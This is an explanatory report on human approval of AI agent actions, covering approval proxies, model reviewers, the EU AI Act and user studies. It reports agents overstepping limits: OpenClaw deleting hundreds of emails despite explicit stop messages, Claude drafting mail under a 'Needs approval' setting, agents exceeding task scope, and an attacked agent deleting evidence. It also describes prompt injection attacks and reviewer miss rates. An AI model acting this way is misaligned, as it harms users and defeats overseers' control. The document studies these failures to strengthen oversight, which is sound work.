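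5. **Execution.** The proxy checks that the hash still matches and that nobody has used the approval before, then sends the stored call. If the model has rewritten the digest in the meantime, the new version needs a new approval.
6. **Record.** The proxy logs the arguments, the decision, the person who made it and the chat service's reply.

The call's arguments have to identify exactly what the action will affect. If an employee approves "delete everything older than 15 February", the agent's search may find different messages when the call runs. If she approves a list of 214 message IDs instead, the call can delete only those messages. If she approves sharing a document, the hash should cover the document's contents as well as its address, since someone could edit the document afterwards.

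The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) supports several of these steps. It recommends binding requests to their time and context, giving them an expiry time, and logging the exact parameters and identities. It also warns that a server the user has approved can often gain new capabilities or access to more data without new approval. A proxy should therefore cancel standing approvals for a tool when the tool changes.

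### When the rule is only an instruction

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting mail anyway, according to her posts (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Yue's screenshot shows four messages to the agent in about three minutes. At 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing. A minute later she wrote "Do not do that", and by 6:03 she was writing "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, including one commented "Nuclear option" that was meant to trash all mail older than 15 February that wasn't on the agent's list to keep. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. It stopped only when she killed all its processes, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini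 Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* puts the loss at hundreds of emails. If the commands only moved them to Gmail's trash, she would normally have had 30 days to restore them.

Yue had used the same approach on a small test inbox, where it worked well. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the program replaces earlier text in the model's context with a shorter version to make room. By her account, compaction removed her instruction. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an incident record with an AI-generated summary, instead describes the agent as ignoring the instruction. If Yue is right, even a model that always followed instructions would have failed, because hers was no longer in its context. That doesn't explain why her later messages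 had no effect. The program may not have passed them to the model until its current series of commands had finished.

Afterwards the agent wrote that it had violated her instruction and that "It won't happen again". That message is also text, so another compaction could remove it.

A proxy that required approval for deletions would have held the first delete call until Yue answered, regardless of what was in the model's context. She also needed a stop control that acted on the program directly and worked from her phone. An international report by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), to which Yue contributed, lists interruptibility and human oversight as separate principles for managing agents. Her case shows the difference because she was watching the agent and knew what was wrong but had no quick way to stop it.

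Many software teams rely on written instructions in the same way. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examines security rules in CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. A classifier estimated that the product's built-in controls covered 16.6% of these rules, and only 6.9% of those about authorisation or approval. The 16.6% figure is too high, because human checks confirmed only about a third of the classifier's matches. Permission patterns based on commands or file locations also can't check rules about content, such as "never commit secrets".

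### What five commercial agents did

Finished products also vary in how consistently they ask for approval. Michael and Roesner tested five agents in May and June. They gave each chatbot access to a Gmail account and each desktop agent access to a folder, then tried ordinary tasks under every available setting. The fifth agent, ChatGPT's agent mode, had no permissions for the user to grant.

In chat mode, ChatGPT asked the user to approve every action covered by a permission, and the researchers found no way to give approval in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail without asking.

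Anthropic's Claude chatbot had three settings for each tool: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Claude created an email draft without asking when "Needs approval" was selected, and the browser's log showed that the call had been marked as not requiring approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. They concluded that a model reviewer sometimes makes the decision under this setting, and that users can't turn the reviewer off without blocking the tool. They reproduced the behaviour at least three times and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. The harm was small, because the user had asked for an email and creating a draft doesn't send it. But someone who selects "Needs approval" would reasonably expect to be asked every time, and can't tell which other calls might go ahead without their approval.

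Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, asked for permission before deleting files in a folder, but the researchers found no way to withdraw that permission within the app. Old sessions still had it when reopened. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, let users switch its model reviewer on or off, but only for all tools in a session at once.

Both companies have since changed their products. In June, OpenAI began letting ChatGPT users choose when connected apps ask for permission. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four options: always ask, ask before changes, ask before higher-risk actions, or, for some individual apps, allow everything. Administrators can set defaults for company accounts, and employees on those accounts can't choose "Always allow" from an approval request. OpenAI says the model reviewer appears in its desktop app's permissions menu only after the user enables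 it in settings.

Anthropic made model review the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). On 22 October the company announced the same change for most Claude apps on those plans, starting the following week. Enterprise administrators are to receive an email before their default changes.

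Users now see the reviewer as a named mode, which is more transparent than the hidden review Michael and Roesner found. But the announcement doesn't mention the "Needs approval" setting for connected tools. A company can test how the setting works by selecting it and asking Claude for an email draft. This is especially important for the Microsoft 365 connector, because Anthropic plans to rely on users' approval for the write tools it turns on from 9 December.

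### How a model reviewer decides

Most actions never reach auto mode, Anthropic's model reviewer, according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Read-only tools run immediately, as do actions that match a user's narrow allow rules. Edits to files inside the current project also skip the reviewer, because a developer can review them through version control. The reviewer examines everything else, including calls to outside services.

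The reviewer works in two stages. First, a model answers only yes or no to whether the action should be blocked, with an instruction to block if in doubt. If the answer is yes, the model reviews the action again, this time reasoning before it decides. More than twenty rules describe what to block, such as destroying data, sending it outside the company, weakening security or interfering with other people's work. The reviewer also has to judge whether the user authorised the specific action. A request to "clean up my branches", for instance, doesn't authorise deleting a whole batch of them.

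The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tools' results or the agent's explanations. Instructions in a hostile email therefore can't reach the reviewer directly, and the agent's explanations can't lead it to approve a dangerous action. But the reviewer also can't check whether the agent found a job number in a search result or made it up.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks a person to take over. If it is running non-interactively, as a scheduled digest agent might, it stops instead.

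Anthropic published error rates for an early version:

| What was tested | Number of actions | Error rate after first stage | Error rate after both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real cases of overreach wrongly allowed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks wrongly allowed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage greatly reduces interruptions but lets dangerous actions through more often. The 17% is based on only 52 cases of overreach, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. Anthropic advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

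Anthropic strengthened the reviewer after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it with synthetic attacks. Its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In a separate test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Only 0.09% of attempts worked against the newest Claude models even without a reviewer, so there was little for auto mode to improve. The test is more informative about OpenAI's reviewer, because attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with the reviewer on.

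#### Reviewers can't apply a rule nobody stated

Outside researchers found much higher error rates when agents exceeded their permissions. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. The tools' LLM reviewers approved 54%, 93% and 80%, respectively, of the actions that exceeded the permitted scope, and blocked 37%, 10% and 31% of the permitted actions. There was no statistically significant evidence that the reviewers could tell the two kinds of action apart.

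But in most cases the reviewers had no way to know the limit. Of the 143 actions outside the permitted scope, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor the tool results. In one case, a user asked an agent to delete old files for a range of tickets without saying whose. The reviewer approved deleting a colleague's files, but the test's answer key allowed deleting only the user's own.

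The researchers then added a statement of the limits to each request and had the reviewers judge the same actions again. Claude Code now missed 8% of the actions outside the scope, Qwen Code 20%, and Codex between 20% and 26% in two runs. All three blocked 3% or less of the permitted actions. When the tasks were repeated with the statement, the agents also stopped proposing forbidden actions, with none in 384 runs.

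A stronger reviewer model didn't reliably help. Claude Opus 5.5 appeared to reduce Claude Code's misses from ten out of 24 to one, but it had refused all 197 second-stage requests, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

These were software tasks, but office requests can be just as vague. "Tidy my inbox" doesn't specify whether the agent may delete mail or touch the shared complaints mailbox. "Archive newsletters in my own inbox, and delete nothing" gives the agent and the reviewer a limit to apply. Because an agent can lose track of or ignore this instruction, a proxy should also enforce the parts that code can check, such as the ban on deletion.

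### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight only for systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, avoid relying on them too much, override their output and stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

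Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. In employment, these include filtering job applications, deciding on promotions or dismissals, and monitoring workers' performance. An agent that only summarises mail and posts the summary would normally fall outside the list. It could be covered if a company also used it to rank applicants who email their CVs, or if a manager used its summaries to assess how well each employee answers customers.

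The EU AI Act's high-risk rules for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The original date was 2 August 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The law firm Cooley reports that the regulation changing the date entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original date.

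Even for high-risk systems, Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. Oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and use, so a trained supervisor with a working stop control may sometimes be enough. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. With some exceptions, two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it.

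### What official guidance recommends

The NSA's guidance on the Model Context Protocol is advisory and doesn't list actions that need approval. It notes that the protocol can't enforce its security principles, so enforcement is up to the people who build and configure each product. The protocol also recommends, but doesn't require, that a person be able to deny tool calls.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework recommends that organisations define, assess and document how people will oversee AI systems, but lets them decide which actions need approval. David C's post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre is also advice, and focuses on limiting the damage when a model follows a hostile instruction. A customer's contract could make any of these recommendations binding on a company.

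### Which actions should need approval?

Neither the AI Act nor this guidance lists the actions that need approval for ordinary office agents, so companies have to choose their own criteria or accept a vendor's. OpenAI gives extra scrutiny to actions that affect another service, expose sensitive information or are hard to undo. Its examples include sending a message, deleting a record, changing who can open a file and buying something. Anthropic designed auto mode to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. Microsoft's rule for Copilot covers actions that change content or send it out.

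These lists combine four criteria, each of which misses something:

| Criterion | Example of an action that needs approval | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to reverse | Permanently deleting mail | A post that the agent can delete but colleagues have already read |
| External recipient | Emailing a customer | A salary figure in an internal channel |
| Sensitive data | Posting about someone's health | Cancelling an important meeting |
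| High cost | Making a payment | Many small purchases |

The morning digest looks safe if a company considers only recipients and cost, because it stays inside the company and costs almost nothing to post. It looks riskier if the company also considers that the digest may contain sensitive data and that readers can't unsee it. A sensible rule might let the digest go out automatically on most days but hold it for approval if it mentions pay, health or redundancies. A word filter could catch the obvious cases but would miss a sentence such as "Tom won't be with us after March".

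Vendors forbid some actions instead of asking the user to approve them. Under Anthropic's Chrome guide, Claude may not make purchases or permanently delete mail, even with the user's approval. Auto mode is designed never to approve sending secrets outside the company, so a user who wants to send them must leave the mode or run the command herself. Prohibitions protect users who would approve anything, but they also block the occasional legitimate request. Some are also hard to enforce with ordinary code. For example, the Chrome guide forbids Claude to carry out instructions from emails, and enforcing that rule depends on recognising those instructions.

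For the remaining actions, a company can compare the loss from interrupting a person with the loss that asking her would prevent. An approval request is worthwhile when p × d × L > c, where p is the chance that the action is harmful, d is the chance that the person notices the problem and refuses, L is the loss the harmful action would cause, and c is the loss from interrupting her.

Suppose each approval request takes an employee 30 seconds, worth 50p, and she stops half of all harmful actions. If one outgoing email in 1,000 causes £5,000 of harm, asking about each email prevents an average of £2.50 of harm. If one channel post in 1,000 causes £200 of harm, asking about each post prevents an average of only 10p, so it isn't worth the interruption. These results depend heavily on how carefully she reads the requests. If she stops only one harmful email in twenty, asking about each email prevents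 an average of just 25p of harm, half of what the interruption costs.

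## Do people stop harmful actions when they are asked to approve them?

In three experiments from 2026, people who were asked to approve actions stopped between 14% and 76% of the harmful ones. The experiments differed in what the approval request showed, how common harmful actions were and how many harmless requests came first.

### Why a high approval rate doesn't prove inattention

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code accepted 93% of its permission prompts. It described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August, the company put the figure at 97%.

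Neither figure shows how carefully people read the prompts. A perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 3% were harmful, and 99.8% if one in 500 were. But a reviewer who refused 3% of requests at random would also approve 97%. To tell these reviewers apart, a researcher has to know which requests were harmful. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

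Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Users are evidently willing to say no, but the difference is weak evidence that they ignore individual requests. They may reject a plan just to have it improved, while a routine command leaves little to discuss.

### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic's best evidence comes from an experiment in which it knew which request was harmful. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially prepared environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

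Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the harmful command they were asked to approve. Anthropic's model reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers approved. It allowed six that testers refused.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop fits approval fatigue, although people who click quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts. Fatigue can't fully explain the results, because testers failed to refuse most of the dangerous commands even early on. Some may have assumed that commands in a test environment couldn't do real damage.

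Anthropic published the study to support making its model reviewer the default, so it had an interest in the result. A clearly dangerous command is also easy for a model reviewer to catch, but an early version of the same reviewer missed 17% of real cases of overreach.

The company also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those sessions, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the model reviewer. But users chose their own mode, and the two groups may have been doing different work, so manual approval may not have caused the difference.

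### Why "ask" undid the benefit of standing rules

Yan tested 113 people who were closer to ordinary office workers. They lived in the United States and did not work in the software industry. Each supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, calendar tasks and a trip to the airport. The day's tasks required 11 of the 18 actions the assistant proposed. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet. Every approval request described the action in plain language.

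One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model reviewer let some actions run and sent the rest to the participant. The third group began by setting a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| | Approve every action | Model reviewer | Standing rules |
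|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach stopped | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The model reviewer correctly sent all seven overreach actions to the participants for a final decision, and handled the other eight actions, none of them overreach, by itself. The participants approved 46% of the overreach actions.

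Standing rules should have worked better, because a "never" rule stops an action even when nobody is paying attention, but participants chose "never" for only 16 of their 140 rules. They chose "allow" for 10 and "ask" for the other 114, which left those decisions for later.

The 35 participants in this group faced 245 overreach actions in total. "Never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 run. "Ask" rules sent the remaining 199 to the participants, who approved 133. They explicitly approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead.

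These participants approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action. Even if they had refused requests as often as that group, their rules would have stopped only about 61% of overreach, barely more than having no rules at all.

Part of this gap could arise because the strictest people had set "never" rules and so received fewer requests, but that doesn't explain the lounge pass. Of the 35 people with standing rules, 31 received a request about it and 19 approved. Even if the other four had been asked and refused, 54% would have approved, compared with 32% in the group without rules. Yan's experiment can't show why. Perhaps people who have just written rules feel they have already made the important decisions. People with standing rules reported as much control as the other groups, although they stopped fewer actions.

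Choosing "ask" was understandable because the categories were broad. A rule never to spend money would have blocked the airport ride that the task required. In the private-information category, "never" would have blocked only overreach, but participants had no way of knowing that in advance, and 23 of 35 chose "ask".

Participants were also stricter when they judged some example actions before the simulated day than when they were asked for approval during it. When an "ask" rule required their approval for an overreach action they had said the assistant should never take, they approved it in 24 of 56 cases.

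Yan suggests narrower rules, which are easier to commit to. If a user keeps approving messages to one colleague, the software could offer to stop asking about that recipient but keep asking about new ones. The software must also recognise which tools a rule covers, which Yan's classifier sometimes failed to do.

The experiment probably overstates how often people stop overreach at work, because seven of the 18 actions were overreach, which regularly gave participants a reason to say no. The money and messages were imaginary, though, which could have had the opposite effect. Yan also counted any action outside the task as overreach, including a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which 88% of the first group approved. Some of those who approved the call may have read the request carefully and welcomed the offer.

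The difference between standing rules and per-action approval is more reliable than the difference between standing rules and the model reviewer, which was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan also recruited extra participants only for the standing-rules group, but the original randomly assigned sample gave a similar result.

### When every step is allowed and the result is forbidden

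Some harmful actions look harmless even to someone who reads the request carefully. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of an agent that handles invoices:

1. A user asks the agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the company's outside auditor the summary totals only.
2. The agent reads the invoices, as it must.
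3. A note from a vendor contains a planted instruction, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv.
4. The agent asks for approval to send report.csv to the auditor.

The user has permitted the tool and the recipient, and the file name is ordinary. The action is harmful because the file was made from rows that the user had originally restricted. An approval request that shows only the last step leaves out the information the user needs to spot this.

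The digest agent could cause the same problem with a single line. "Priya moves to grade 7" looks like routine news unless the approval request also shows that the line came from a confidential pay letter and that the employee had told the agent to leave out pay.

Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of approval request on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. They assigned 20 volunteers to each kind and asked each person to make 12 decisions, for 960 in total. Half of the proposed actions broke the user's restrictions.

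| What the request showed | Harmful actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact tool, file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

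In the invoice example, the last version quoted the user's restriction, showed how the agent had made the file and stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. It didn't state that sending the file would break the restriction, so the participant still had to judge that.

More information clearly helped, but the benefit of arranging it around the consequence is uncertain. After adjustment for the kind of task and other factors, the version arranged this way reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. For violations that depended on several steps, participants approved seven of 30 with each version.

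Participants also took about twice as long to answer the better requests as the short description, and they refused slightly more of the legitimate actions. A company that measured only how often people approved harmful actions could mistake a general reluctance to approve for better judgement.

The conditions favoured careful reading. Sessions lasted about 20 minutes and every second proposal was harmful, whereas in normal work a month might pass without one. The consequence statements were also correct, but a real product would have to work out the consequences itself. The researchers built a monitor to do this by tracking which files and messages each new file came from, much as information-flow control does. In a separate test, it flagged 89.2% of the violations.

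When the monitor automatically blocked violations and uncertain cases without asking a person, one agent carried out harmful actions in six of 120 attacked runs instead of 52. It completed 100 of 120 ordinary tasks instead of 104. These results aren't directly comparable with those from the volunteers, because the tests were different, but they suggest that software should block the violations it can recognise before asking anyone.

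### When the agent misleads the person watching it

An employee's judgement is also limited by what the agent tells her. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice when an attack has turned their agent against them. They recruited 303 participants online and gave each three of nine realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or planning a trip. Every task contained an attack. In the email task, a hostile message made the agent reply with private information and then delete the evidence.

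Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. The result depended on the warning they had seen:

- With one disclaimer at the start, 8.6% noticed something.
- With a reminder beside every answer, 20.0% did.
- With an alert that interrupted the task when the agent's output was suspicious, 25.0% did.

The paper's headline figure of 8.6% therefore applies only to people who saw the weakest warning, not to all 303 participants. Only 2.7% correctly identified the attack. The paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes, so the exact differences between the warnings are uncertain. But even when an alert interrupted them at the right moment, most people didn't report anything wrong.

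Interruptions helped most when the answer was easy to check. In a web search task, the alert raised the share of people who noticed from 9.8% to 50%. In the email task, it raised the share only from 9.3% to 15%, because people had to examine the messages in detail to check the answer. Someone who receives a false morning digest would have to do the same.

Warnings could also give people false confidence: participants who missed the attack often trusted the agent more afterwards, and some said the alerts had made the system seem well protected. Technical expertise didn't help people notice the attack. Among participants who saw only the first disclaimer, 6.8% of those with advanced technical or coding expertise noticed something, compared with 9.6% of the others. Many participants were concentrating on the task, and experts tended to judge the quality of the agent's work without asking how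 it had produced it.

Participants in Li and colleagues' study did not have to approve the harmful actions, so the study measured whether people noticed them, not whether they refused them. Its result can't replace Yan's as an estimate of how many harmful actions people stop, but it shows that an employee who only watches an agent work may not provide much protection.

### What people do at work

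Software developers have the most experience with approval requests because coding agents adopted them early. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. These habits are self-reported, so the true figures for skimming and automatic approval are probably higher.

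Developers don't treat all requests alike. About 77% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain greater privileges more closely, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. An overall approval rate doesn't show this difference, because a developer could approve hundreds of file searches without reading them and still examine the one deletion.

One interviewee explained the pressure to click through approvals by saying that an agent "defeats the point of being faster" if it needs a click every ten seconds. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may only be tired. Software that learns new "allow" rules from a user's past clicks, including the narrower rules Yan suggests, could therefore allow actions the user doesn't want. Asking the user to confirm each proposed rule reduces this risk if she reads the request.

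Experienced users also supervise agents by interrupting them. Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy found that new users of Claude Code used automatic approval 20% of the time, compared with more than 40% for those with at least 750 sessions. The rate of interrupting the agent also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that these users let the agent work for longer but step in when something looks unusual.

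That is a reasonable way to supervise a coding agent whose changes are easy to reverse. But an interruption may only correct a misunderstanding or add a detail, so the figures don't show that experienced users stop more harm. The growth in automatic approval may not show growing trust either. The product asks about every action by default, according to Anthropic's text reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), and some users may have changed a setting they never liked.

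*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. Problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval request gave too little information for the user to judge it. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

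People rarely post online about a harmful action they refused, so these reports can't show how often approval works. But telling employees to read requests more carefully isn't enough, because the users in these reports who switched off approval never saw one, and in the other cases careful reading might not have revealed the danger.

### What 200 approvals a day would cost

In Yan's experiment, the group that approved every action spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 decisions, or 7.9 seconds each. At that pace, a general office assistant that asked for approval 200 times a day would take about 26 minutes of an employee's time.

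Suppose that one action in 500 is harmful, so the agent proposes 0.4 harmful actions a day. If the employee stopped 60% of them, as Yan's participants roughly did, 0.16 a day would get through, or one about every six working days. Without any approval, one would get through every two and a half working days.

The table also uses the lower rates from Anthropic's experiment.

| Share of harmful actions stopped | One gets through every | Approval time per harmful action stopped |
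|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6.3 working days | 1.8 hours |
| 13.6% | 2.9 working days | 8 hours |
| 5% | 2.6 working days | 22 hours |

The figures of 200 requests and one harmful action in 500 are illustrative. The calculations also assume that every harmful action triggers a request and that each decision takes as long as in Yan's experiment. Someone who stopped only 5% of harmful actions would probably click faster, so the time in the last column is too high for her.

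The most doubtful assumption is that people would still stop 60% of harmful actions. In Yan's experiment, 39% of the actions were overreach. In this example only 0.2% are harmful, so the employee would answer hundreds of harmless requests between harmful ones. This mix is closer to the one in Anthropic's experiment, although its testers judged commands in a coding session rather than emails in plain language.

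In the earlier example of outgoing emails, asking the employee to approve every email is worthwhile only if they stop more than 10% of the harmful ones. Anthropic's average of 13.6% would be slightly above that threshold, but the 5% rate after fifty prompts would be below it.

More informative requests can raise the rate at which people stop harmful actions, but they also take longer. In the test by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 33 seconds with the best version of the request. At that speed, 200 decisions a day would take almost two hours, and 20 would take 11 minutes. The digest agent posts only once a day, so it could easily use such a request, though after a year of harmless digests its owner might approve it out of habit.

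### Can better requests solve the problem?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", a deeper flaw in human approval than badly designed requests. To judge an agent's action, people need to understand the work, know what the agent has done so far and pay attention. When the agent does the work, they get less practice and lose track of the details, and a long run of correct actions makes it harder to stay alert. As agents improve, their remaining mistakes therefore become harder for people to catch. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983.

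They also warn of a feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents may learn to write requests that are easy to approve rather than easy to check.

The evidence for the full argument is indirect. Much of it comes from older automation and from people using AI to write or answer questions, not from employees who spent months approving an agent's actions. The falling refusal rate in Anthropic's experiment supports the point about attention, but one session is too short to show a loss of skill. The researchers describe the training loop as a possibility but did not measure it.

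Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, reach a similar conclusion from fieldwork with a computational biology team that tests how agents perform laboratory tasks. Agents sometimes appeared to finish a task, but a closer look showed that they had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. Passi and Singh argue that people can intervene effectively only if they already understand the system, can see what it is doing and have real control over it.

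Their larger objection is that a company can put an employee in charge of approvals without giving her the time, training or authority to refuse, and then blame her when something goes wrong. Passi and Singh call such people "moral crumple zones", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. They want agent developers and the companies that deploy agents to share responsibility. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) makes a related recommendation, that rules should require a demonstrated ability to override the system, not just the presence of a reviewer. Passi co-wrote both of the longer works, so their agreement counts for less than agreement between two independent teams would.

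Other researchers think better-designed requests can do much more. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, requests that showed the action's details, history and consequence cut harmful approvals by more than half. Li and colleagues recommend warnings that interrupt people and are easy to verify. Zhong and colleagues would replace most requests with one final review. Their experimental filesystem keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them, and requests approval during the task only for sensitive access, such as reading a password file.

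The agents found and reversed the damage themselves in eight of 11 test tasks with hidden side effects. In the other three, the changes stayed separate, so the user could still reject them if she noticed them. On 112 routine tasks, agents using the filesystem interacted with the user less and succeeded as often as before. The method suits files better than messages, for which the closest equivalent is a draft.

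Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, and several of their remedies are software changes, including batch review and pauses before important decisions. But they reply that explanations help only people who still have the attention and knowledge to use them. No screen design can help someone who has been approving requests all day or who never understood the work. Companies would also need to rotate reviewers, schedule breaks and have people regularly do the task without AI.

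Neither side defends the conventional prompt with a short description, but they disagree about whether a better request would still work after weeks in which almost every action was harmless. Hossain and colleagues tested good requests in short sessions where harmful actions were common, while Anthropic tested ordinary command prompts with a rare harmful action. Testing good requests over several weeks with rare harmful actions would help settle the question.

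Critics currently have the stronger case about agents that ask for approval hundreds of times a day. Even with the best version of the request, and when attacks were frequent, participants approved almost a quarter of the harmful actions. Better design seems more promising for a few important decisions, where an employee has time to read the history and can refuse without falling behind.

A company can also measure how well its own employees catch harmful actions. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether the reviewer notices them. A proxy could occasionally show an employee a made-up request to post a customer's details in the wrong channel, then discard it whatever the employee answers. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results in performance reviews.

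Small tests are also unreliable. If an employee catches six of ten planted requests, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%. Combining many employees' results gives a better estimate of the overall rate. If the company doesn't keep individual scores, managers can't use them against anyone.
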